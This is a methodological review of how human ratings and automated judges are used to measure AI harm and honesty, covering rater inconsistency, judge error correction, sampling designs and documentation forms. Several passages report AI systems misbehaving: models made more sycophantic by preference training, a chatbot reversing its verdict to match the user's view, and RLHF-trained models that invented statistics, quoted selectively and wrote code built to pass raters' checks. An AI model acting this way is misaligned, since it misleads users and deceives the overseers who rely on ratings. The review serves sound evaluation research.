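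The other three pairs are better evidence, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. On these, 16.7 percent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Raters as a group also scored the first version 15 points higher, so the two may not be equivalent. The first mentions "ignoring alarms", while the second mentions maximising power output. A pair about finding security flaws in an app is more convincing. Its two versions had average scores of 48 and 49, yet 22 percent of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Only 5 percent did so for two harmless questions about where bank executives had studied. People's scores seem to be less stable when the right score is less obvious, as the theory predicts.

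In their closest look at PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only pairs of ratings in which one person had scored the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The two scores differed by an average of 35 points across the 44 remaining pairs. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

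The sample of 44 pairs is small, and the classification depends heavily on the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues classified pairs partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They labelled as non-attitudes all 18 pairs about greetings and similar pleasantries, 7 of the 8 about facts, and none of the other 18. Only four pairs concerned contested values, where the researchers expect the most serious problems for AI alignment. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently and that nobody can observe what the raters were thinking. They analysed only inconsistent pairs, so the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items.

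Some of the contradictions may also come from the way PRISM collected ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that after the opening message, people rated two replies from the same model at every turn. Short replies can be identical, so a rater may have seen the same text twice on one screen and moved the sliders apart just to choose one. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which could be a slider that the rater barely touched. This can't fully explain the greeting, which has three scores for one model's reply.

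### The 18.6 percent result

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. If unstable raters are more lenient, adding more of them won't correct the error, and datasets that include them will understate harm.

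PluriHarms has no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to measure consistency in another way. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected in random groups of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across all prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But prompts on the same theme aren't equally harmful. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm, while another gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 100 to a request for methods. If their scores vary equally overall, the first rater counts as more consistent, although the second has distinguished the prompts better. Strict raters who score near the top of the scale also have less room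 to vary within a theme. The filter may therefore select strict raters as well as stable ones, which would explain at least part of the 13-point gap.

The figure of 18.6 percent is also hard to trace. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a simulation in which they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Adding the two counts gives 28, or 18.7 percent, but that sum would not be the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

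The paper doesn't report how many labels would change with a random half of the raters. Some surely would, because Li and colleagues designed the dataset so that about 84 percent of its prompts would be intermediate in harmfulness, and a vote among five people on such prompts can easily go either way. The result shows that harm labels for borderline prompts depend on who rates them, but it is weak evidence that unstable raters are the cause.

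A critic could argue that the four categories are unnecessary even if ratings are unstable, because statistical models can already estimate how noisy each rater and each item is, and random errors shrink as ratings accumulate. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the categories need different treatment, since a rating with no opinion behind it should be dropped, while one that depends on the wording can still be informative about that wording. They add that the errors lean towards leniency, so ordinary noise models handle them badly. The second reply is only as good as the inconsistency ratio. The first is stronger, but it doesn't favour their approach over a richer noise model, since both work best when the same person has rated the same thing more than once, which few preference datasets allow.

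Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among raters who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention is not the only cause. They don't establish how common the problem is, or whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve the models trained on the ratings.

### Convincing, true and believed

A rater's opinion can be stable and still be wrong. Suppose a chatbot tells a user with diabetes that a five-day fast is safe. A rater can report whether the answer sounds convincing, but judging whether it is true requires medical knowledge. Whether the chatbot was dishonest is a separate question from whether its answer was true.

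| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Raters found the answer convincing | Their ratings |
| The answer is true | A check against a reliable source |
| The model believes the answer | Its answers to the same question in other circumstances, or evidence about its internal workings |

Ratings are often good evidence for the first claim only. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back to compare chatbots without knowing which was which. The participants preferred models that had been trained on PRISM ratings. That training had also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter people or agree with them. A model can therefore get high ratings in a short conversation even though it has become less honest.

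Truth is easier to judge than deception. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people and language models tried to talk others into wrong answers. Judges labelled statements as false, or as misleading if they were technically true but encouraged the wrong conclusion. "Misleading" had the lowest agreement of any category, with a kappa of 0.36 and an alpha of 0.44. The low agreement mattered little in this study because persuaders misled without also saying something false in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. It would matter more for a model that avoids outright falsehoods.

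The third claim usually requires comparisons that a person rating one answer can't make. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reproduces an example in which a chatbot comments on the same argument three times. The chatbot calls the argument strong when the user claims to like it and unconvincing when the user claims to dislike it. A rater who saw only one of these comments could easily find it reasonable. The same document warns that training can reward false beliefs, so that a system might "honestly believe" something untrue. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) avoids the question by reporting what models did and making no claim about what they represent internally.

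### Raters with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. They used questions with known answers, so they could measure the raters' mistakes.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model built for that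 task and another with a reward model based on general preferences.

| Task | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the share of model outputs that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely made the models more accurate. On the reading task, the trained models invented statistics or quoted the story selectively. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that raters tried. Raters put no less effort into checking the trained models' outputs, spending slightly longer on the programs and using all three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions.

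The time limit probably explains much of the raters' poor performance on the reading task. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Even before RLHF, the raters' error rate was not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing. The answer key also came from people, three to five per question, but they had no time limit.

A later critique casts doubt on the claim about training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that during RLHF the model received only the beginning of each story. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, that wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible.

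Chandna and colleagues retrained the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved. They had too little computing power to test the other two settings and did not repeat the human ratings. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short.

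The original authors replied that they had deliberately limited the information as part of a realistic design, and pointed to earlier research in which human judges couldn't read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that the 2024 paper never mentions the cuts. Their objection seems right for ordinary RLHF, since a developer would normally let a model see the text it has to answer questions about. The objection also weakens any inference that the model was dishonest. A model that learned from fragments mostly had to guess, so its confident arguments for wrong answers don't show that it had the right answer and hid it.

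The raters made these errors regardless of why the models produced those outputs, and such errors can distort a comparison. Suppose models A and B each give false answers to 40 of 100 questions. If raters miss 30 percent of A's false answers and 48 percent of B's, the rates found before and after training in the programming task, they will catch 28 false answers from A and about 21 from B, and B will look more honest because its false answers are harder to spot.

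More recent work suggests that raters' judgments also depend on what they see beside an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which half of an AI's answers were wrong. The experiment measured *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was very high when people saw an explanation that only supported the answer, and lowest when they saw points for and against it. An honesty evaluation that shows raters a model's own defence of its answer is closer to the first case.

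### What readers need to know about a judgment

A paper should report how many items raters judged twice, how far apart the two judgments were, and how often the labels matched. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. That many repeats will reveal a rater who clicks at random, but it is too few to rank the others finely. If a rater matches on 15 of 20 repeats, their true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent.

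The time between two ratings affects what a changed answer means. After a few minutes, raters may remember their first answer. After a long project, they may have improved, or they may be tired, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes as a drawback of repeated ratings. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after practice to study how their competence developed. A changed label in such a study could be a correction. Papers should also report stability by type of item, because unstable scores for greetings reveal little about judgments of harm.

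**Time per item.** Readers need to know the time limit, how long raters spent and how much they had to read. A typical time close to the limit, as in the reading task, suggests that raters ran out of time.

Working conditions might matter over longer periods too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained distress come to prefer answers that comfort a user immediately over answers that soon direct the user to help. This is still a hypothesis, because they cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators but no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels. If raters under strain produced 20 percent of the labels and were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer would rise by 3 percentage points. Adding more raters under the same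 conditions would not reduce that increase. Testing the idea would require records of working hours, breaks and exposure to disturbing material, which outside researchers can rarely get.

**Access to sources.** A paper should state whether raters could search the web, run code or read the document an answer was about. Quotations supplied by the model are not a substitute for this access. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that even a perfectly logical reader can become overconfident when a system picks examples that fit what the reader already thinks, because the reader treats each example as new evidence.

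**Expertise matched to the question.** "Expert raters" is too vague, since a doctor may be no better than anyone else at checking a program. Relevant experience doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as Wen and colleagues found with programmers. The best evidence is the raters' accuracy on items with known answers, reported separately for true and false answers and for each model in the comparison. Like kappa, a single figure for accuracy or false trust depends on the mix of items. Suppose raters accept 80 percent of true answers and 60 percent of false ones. If half of all answers are false, 43 percent of the answers they accept will be false, compared with 8 percent if a tenth of all answers are false.

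**The "cannot tell" option.** Wen and colleagues let raters state 50 percent confidence, but set the payments to discourage it and counted it as rejecting the answer. Other researchers might drop such ratings or force a choice. Suppose raters call 60 of 100 answers true and 10 false, and can't tell about the other 30. A developer could report that 60 percent of the answers were true, 86 percent if it leaves out the uncertain ones, or 90 percent if it counts only answers marked false as failures. A paper should therefore report whether raters had the option, how often they used it and how the researchers counted it. If raters often can't tell, the results show a limit of the raters or their tools.

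## Human labels as the check on automated judges

A developer might collect 10,000 answers from a model, have an automated judge label all of them, and ask people to label only 400. The published harm rate comes from the judge, but the 400 human labels are the only evidence that the judge's labels are right.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers usually support automated judges by showing that the judges' scores correlate with human scores. But reviews of how researchers collect human scores have found vague instructions and undefined criteria, and agreement with poor labels is not evidence that a judge is good.

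### Validating a judge step by step

Suppose the judge flags 800 of the 10,000 answers as harmful, or 8 percent. The researchers draw 400 answers at random from the same 10,000, and people label them:

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| Judge: harmless | 9 | 359 | 368 |
| Total | 30 | 370 | 400 |

The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers it flags, here 21 of 30, or 0.70. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers it does not flag, here 359 of 370, or 0.97. Both figures are calculated by taking the human labels as correct.

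How researchers draw the sample can change these figures a great deal. When harm is rare, they may label 200 flagged and 200 unflagged answers to include more harmful ones. They would find about 131 harmful answers in the flagged group and 5 in the other, so the judge would seem to have caught 131 of 136, a sensitivity of 0.96. But each flagged answer in this sample represents 4 of the 10,000, and each unflagged one 46. With those weights, sensitivity is about 0.70 again. Readers can check this only if the paper reports how the researchers drew the sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that convenience samples are common and that researchers don't usually justify their size.

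The raters should label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. A rater who sees "harmful" next to an answer may look harder for harm or defer to the judge, which would raise agreement even though the judge is no better. The raters and the judge also need to answer the same question. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at studies that tested judges on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. The human raters had scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once, but some of the judges used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one paper gave its judge no definition of fluency. If researchers rewrite the judge's instructions after seeing its mistakes, they need a fresh sample to test the new version.

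At least two people should label each answer independently, so that the judge's agreement with people can be compared with people's agreement with each other. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, report that on one medical benchmark a panel of models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, slightly above the clinicians' 0.43 with each other.

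Comparing a judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other can mislead when the judge is scored against a majority vote. Suppose three raters and a judge each give the right yes-or-no label 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Any two raters will agree on 68 percent of answers, but the judge will agree with the majority vote on 74 percent, because the vote cancels some of the raters' errors. A paper could truthfully report that the judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other, even though the judge is no more accurate than any single rater. A fair comparison scores each rater against the other raters, and scores the judge against those same other raters.

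In the table, the judge and the people agree on 380 of 400 answers (95 percent), and kappa is 0.65. The last step is to calculate the judge's error rates separately for each type of harm and each model. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities, so an average would have described few of the qualities well.

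When harm is rated on a graded scale, the most serious mistakes deserve to be reported separately. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) uses a *critical-miss rate*, the share of severe failures that a judge rates as minor or acceptable. The rate was 44 percent for the smallest judge tested and about 10 percent for two larger ones. The reference ratings came from a stronger model rather than humans, and that model's own rate was 4 percent when compared with itself.

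### Correcting the flagged rate

Written with sensitivity and specificity, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for an imperfect judge is

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving it for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for uses such as medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges. If a judge flags 8 percent of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97, the true rate is 0.05 / 0.67, or 7.5 percent. If the specificity is 0.93 instead, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.63, or 1.6 percent, because the judge wrongly flags 7 percent of harmless answers, and these make up most of the 8 percent. At 0.92, the formula gives a true rate of zero.

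Among the 370 harmless answers in the sample, 0.97 corresponds to 11 false alarms and 0.93 to 26. The corrected rate therefore needs a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides such an interval, which runs from about 4 to 11 percent in the example. Over 90 percent of the variance comes from the 400 human labels, so having the judge label another 10,000 answers would barely narrow the interval.

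Lee and colleagues also show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low, because there are many harmless answers to flag by mistake, and too low when the true rate is high. For the judge in the example, the error changes direction at a true rate of about 9 percent.

Overall agreement can't replace the two error rates. If a judge flags 8 percent of answers and agrees with people on 95 percent, the true rate could be 3 percent if every disagreement is a false alarm, or 13 percent if every disagreement is a missed harm. The two cases worked out above have similar overall agreement, 95 and 93 percent, but very different true rates, 7.5 and 1.6 percent.

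Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, give an example from outside safety, a grammar test in which one sentence of each pair should sound more natural than the other. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. In 19 "problem pairs", no more than half of them chose the sentence that the test's creators intended. Three language models judged the same pairs, and each agreed with the majority of people on 94 to 95 percent of them, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the models found only 9 to 20 percent of the problem pairs, while a single person found 47 percent. The models nearly always chose the intended sentence, which produces high agreement when most of the labels are right. Nineteen pairs is a small sample, and the gap was much smaller on a larger French test, where the models found 38 to 46 percent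 of the problem pairs and a single person found 50 percent.

### How many human labels to collect

Kim objects to using human labels only to approve the judge and then discarding them. In Kim's *two-stage design*, the judge labels every item and people label a sample drawn with known probabilities. The researchers then use the sample to estimate how a person would have labeled the rest.

In the example, people called 21 of the 32 flagged answers harmful and 9 of the 368 unflagged ones. At those rates, the 800 flagged answers in the full set include 525 harmful ones, and the 9,200 unflagged answers include 225. The total is 750, or 7.5 percent. The estimate is the same as before, but its margin of error is smaller:

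| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 7.5% | ±3.1 points |
| The 400 human labels alone | 7.5% | ±2.6 points |
| Two-stage design | 7.5% | ±2.0 points |

Here the correction formula gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge altogether. In the two-stage design, a bad judge adds little precision but can't do much harm, because the design's validity depends on sampling probabilities that the researchers set themselves.

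Kim's method also lets researchers plan the number of human labels in advance. Let N be the number of items the judge labels, n the number that people label, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. The result is as precise as n* human labels alone, where

1/n* = 1/N + (1/n − 1/N) × (1 − R²)

In the example, R² is about 0.42, so the 400 human labels combined with the judge's ratings give about the same precision as 670 human labels alone. In a case Kim gives, R² is 0.70 and researchers want the precision of 200 human labels. They need 65 human labels if they have 2,000 judge ratings, and at least 60 however many answers the judge rates. When R² is 0.10, the judge saves few human labels. To match the precision of 100 human labels, researchers need 95 with 200 judge ratings and 92 with 400.

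Researchers can also assign more human labels to the topics on which the judge is weaker. For 500 items with an R² of 0.80 and 500 with an R² of 0.30, the best plan for matching 200 human labels uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. A plain random sample would need about 101. Kim finds that this reduces the number of labels only slightly, by at most 12.9 percent across the cases tested. Researchers also have to estimate R² from a pilot study, which is difficult for rare harms because a small pilot may contain hardly any examples.

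### Using one set of error rates for two models

The correction formula has an advantage over the two-stage design. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the share of harmful answers differs between the human-labeled sample and the answers the judge labels. For this to hold, the judge's error rates must depend only on whether an answer is harmful. A developer might therefore measure the error rates once and apply them to every new model.

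Correcting one model's results with judge error rates measured on another model can reverse a comparison. Suppose people check the judge on model A's answers and find a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97. On model B's answers, the sensitivity is the same but the specificity is 0.93, perhaps because model B adds alarming warnings to harmless advice. The judge flags 8 percent of A's answers and 9 percent of B's. Using A's error rates for both models, the corrected rates are 7.5 percent for A and 9.0 percent for B. Using B's own error rates, its corrected rate is 3.2 percent, less than half of A's.

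Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two automated judges graded two models' answers to exam questions with known answers. Fiedler measures each judge's quality by *Youden's J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is the denominator of the correction formula. A judge that guesses has a J of 0, and the smaller J is, the more the formula magnifies any error in the rates. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and the second judge's was 0.18 and 0.53. Using shared error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. On mathematics questions, the judges' quality differed less between models, and the methods worked better.

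In Fiedler's simulations, sharing error rates across models could also be worse than making no correction. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. A small sample will often give an interval for the difference that includes zero, so such an interval doesn't prove that the error rates are the same. Researchers need human labels for each model to check this, so they lose much of the saving they hoped for, at least until they have shown that the judge treats those models alike.

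### When an answer has no single right label

Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on each label or have already settled their differences, and Kim treats human ratings as the gold standard. Many safety judgments don't meet those conditions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies *rating indeterminacy*, where even one rater may consider several labels reasonable. This can happen when the item lacks context or the instructions leave a term such as "toxic" partly undefined.

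A form that accepts only one label hides whether a rater considers other labels reasonable too. Suppose 20 percent of people rating the five-day fasting plan consider only "harmful" reasonable, 50 percent only "harmless", and 30 percent both. If the last group chooses "harmless", 20 percent of the ratings will be "harmful". An automated judge with the same split that chooses "harmful" whenever both labels are reasonable will give that label 50 percent of the time. The judge would appear to disagree with people when it differs only in how it breaks ties. A judge can also match people's forced choices but differ from them about which labels are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover the underlying views from forced choices unless the instructions specify what to do when several labels fit.

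Their alternative is to ask people and the judge to select *every* label that could reasonably apply. They call each selection a response set. For each item, researchers calculate the share of response sets that include each label. In the example, "harmful" appears in 50 percent and "harmless" in 80 percent, for both people and the judge. Researchers then average the squared differences between the human and judge shares over all items, and choose the judge with the lowest result. The people who use the judge decide later how to treat doubtful cases, for example by blocking anything labeled harmful in at least 30 percent of response sets.

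Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing among eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In labelling toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when measured against forced choices. Mistral Small ranked first when the models were measured against response sets, and Claude's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with people's. The final conference version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine models and reports a largest loss of 31 percent.

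These figures depend on simulated human response sets, because the existing datasets had only forced choices. In the simulation, Guerdan and colleagues varied how often a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in the models. Their results show that relying on forced choices can lead to selecting a poor judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

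The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the exact size of the loss. The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, researchers should collect response sets, although these may take raters more effort. If forced choices have already been collected, it helps to collect both kinds of rating for a small part of the data. In the paper's experiments, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as doing it for the full set. If only forced choices are available, researchers should compare the full distributions of human and judge labels, not just the most common labels. The method applies to a fixed list of labels, not to continuous scores.

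### Errors that judges share

Even a large human sample can miss a problem if researchers look only at overall agreement and the judge and the tested model tend to make the same mistakes. Tang and Qu measured this overlap on their English and French grammar tests. Among pairs where most people supported the intended answer, they compared those a language model had wrongly flagged with those it had accepted. Ten other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs. Deleting everything the first model flagged, as someone cleaning up the test might do, raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting pairs at random. Tang and Qu then fixed the procedure in advance, repeated it in Dutch, and found the same pattern. Deleting the flagged pairs barely changed the models' ranking, so it mainly distorted their absolute scores.

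In medicine, a blind spot of this kind could hide dangerous advice. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies that used language models as judges, and 27 of them used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. They warn that a GPT judge may overlook the same errors that a GPT model makes, so high agreement could reflect shared gaps in knowledge.

Few of these studies could have noticed. The median number of human evaluators was two overall and three among the 36 studies that involved any; 13 had none. Thirty-six studies, or 73.5 percent, reported no testing for bias. Only two tested whether a judge favoured its own outputs, and one looked at bias by race, gender or social status. Some studies did far more, including one benchmark that involved 262 physicians.

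Judges can also disagree with each other about safety. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the same GPT-4o mini answers on six criteria, including safety, refusal and warnings. Of the 356 requests, 300 concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar topics. The researchers also translated the answers into five languages to see whether the verdicts changed.

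The judges were more consistent about violence than about advice. On the advice answers, Cohere's Command A gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09. It rarely called an answer unsafe, and when it did, it usually didn't do so in another language. GPT-4o mini, which had written these answers, gave all of them the same safety verdict in every language. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of them unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human labels, so we can't tell from their study which judge was right. Their results show that a harm rate for financial advice may depend heavily on the choice of judge, and that validating a judge on violent requests is not enough.

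Sometimes researchers have no human labels because nobody has made a suitable test. Gautam and colleagues faced this with Norwegian public services and proposed three substitute checks. The scores should separate a safe model from a version with its refusals removed. They should depend more on the tested model than on the judge or the program that asks the questions. And they should be stable across repeated tests. Gautam and colleagues' tool passed all three checks, with ten repetitions, but they say this doesn't prove that the scores reflect safety in real use. A judge could pass while missing a harm that every model involved also misses, so experts in the field would still have to look for such harms.

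### Does a judge only have to match a typical rater?

Developers can reply that human raters make mistakes too. If the alternative to an automated judge is hiring another person, the judge only has to be as good as that person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test.

To test whether a model can replace human raters, researchers have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. They set one rater aside and check, item by item, whether the model or that rater better matches the remaining people. Suppose the model matches them better on 10 of 100 answers, worse on 14 and equally well on 76. The model is then at least as good as the rater on 86 answers, and the rater is at least as good as the model on 90, so the model is behind by 0.04. Because a model is cheaper, the test allows it to be somewhat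 worse. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.1 when it replaces crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. In this example, a significance test shows that the gap is smaller than 0.15 but can't rule out a gap of 0.1. The model therefore "beats" the rater if that person is an expert or a skilled rater, but not if they are a crowdworker.

The researchers repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters. In experiments with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine datasets, though sometimes only after seeing examples of human labels. Results also varied within a dataset. When assessing pictures of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour but had trouble with shape.

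*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the test to 120 answers, which three graduate students and a judge marked as matching or not matching a known correct answer. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge beat two of the three students, and the paper concludes that its judgments "can be confidently relied on". That is reasonable evidence for a simple marking task. But the sample mixed answers from different models and methods, so passing the test once doesn't show that the judge was equally accurate on each.

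The test is much weaker for rare harms, because a judge that calls every answer harmless can pass it. Suppose three raters agree that 5 of 100 answers are harmful, and each rater also flags one more answer that the other two consider harmless. Compared with any one rater, the judge agrees with the other two less on 5 answers, more on 1 and equally on 94. Even with the smallest recommended allowance, the judge beats all three raters, although it missed every answer they agreed was harmful. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels. Safety researchers should use that version and also report sensitivity.

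The larger allowance for experts makes sense given their cost, but it is also hard to justify in safety work, because researchers hire experts when the judgments are difficult, and often when mistakes are dangerous. Calderon and colleagues suggest that when the stakes are high, researchers can require a model to beat more than half of the raters.

The case for accepting a judge that agrees with human raters as often as they agree with each other is strongest where the raters are well qualified, harmful and harmless answers are both common, and a paper would otherwise have relied on one person per answer. Requiring a judge to agree with clinicians more than they agree with each other would make little sense if the clinicians disagree for legitimate reasons. The case is weaker where typical raters are known to fail. A judge that matches people who have three minutes to check a long story would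 accept many of the same false answers.

Even if a judge matches a typical rater on each answer, it isn't a substitute for a group of raters. If thirty people share the work, one person's odd view of fasting plans affects only the answers that person reads, and the other raters' different views partly cancel it. If a judge scores these plans oddly, the error runs through all 10,000 answers, and adding more answers won't average it out. A judge that passes the test therefore deserves about as much trust as one person who labelled everything. Researchers can avoid relying on that one opinion if they continue to have people label a random sample of each model's answers and include those labels in the estimate.

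## What documentation frameworks ask papers to disclose

Several groups of researchers have listed what to disclose about raters, some for datasets, some for single experiments and some for reports on finished AI systems. A developer could complete most of these lists without reporting how many people read each answer or how often they agreed that an answer was harmful.

### Forms for datasets

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements* in 2018 for datasets of text and speech. A data statement describes whose language the dataset contains and who labelled it, including the raters' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. They asked for these details because people's backgrounds affect how they understand what they are labelling. The 2018 version has no entry for how often raters agreed or how their labels were combined.

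*Datasheets for datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018, cover any kind of data, from the reason for collecting it to its maintenance, but include few questions about raters. Dataset creators report who helped collect the data (such as students, crowdworkers or contractors), what they earned, and whether an ethics board reviewed the project. They also report whether they kept the raw data, which for a labelled dataset could include the individual ratings behind each majority vote.

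*CrowdWorkSheets*, which Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, is mostly about raters. It asks dataset creators to provide the exact instructions, explain which parts of the task are subjective, and state whose perspectives they sought out or screened out. It also asks them to describe pay, any analysis of disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the final labels. The questions are open-ended, so a creator can answer them without giving the number of raters per item or a confidence interval.

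All three forms are voluntary. The developer of models A and B might not think to use them, because comparing two models doesn't have to produce a published dataset.

### Forms for experiments

The most detailed form is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, which researchers fill in for experiments where people judge the output of language software. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents its third version. Researchers report how they chose the outputs, how many evaluators took part, how they recruited and trained them, and whether any were experts, acquaintances of the authors or the authors themselves. For each quality that people judged, such as fluency, they copy in the definition and question that evaluators saw. They also report how they combined the ratings, how well evaluators agreed with each other, and how well each one agreed with their own earlier ratings.

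Including the exact question that raters were asked is worthwhile even for simple tasks. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from earlier research: "Is there a dog in this image?" Raters still have to decide whether the dog must be a real animal and whether a wolf counts.

The form has no direct question about raters per item, blinding, the prevalence of each label, or the confidence interval of an agreement score. When reporting the number of evaluators, researchers must leave out those whose work they later excluded, so the count for the DICES safety ratings would be 104 instead of 123. They have to describe their quality checks, but they don't have to report how many people failed them.

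Such a form takes a lot of work to fill in. It has 41 questions about the experiment and another 21 about each quality, so the study in which three psychiatrists scored chatbots on eight scales would need 209 answers, many of them identical. Shimorina and Belz (2022), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*, report that users found the first version mostly straightforward but a considerable burden. They expected researchers to avoid the work unless a conference required it, because the benefits go mainly to people doing follow-up research. Belz and Thomson reply that the form takes less effort with practice and is well worth it, but they give no figures for either claim.

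It is better to fill in a documentation framework's form before the experiment, once the design is final. Most of the questions are then about decisions the researchers have to make anyway. A dated form also makes it harder to change the cut-off for "harmful" or exclude a rater after seeing the results.

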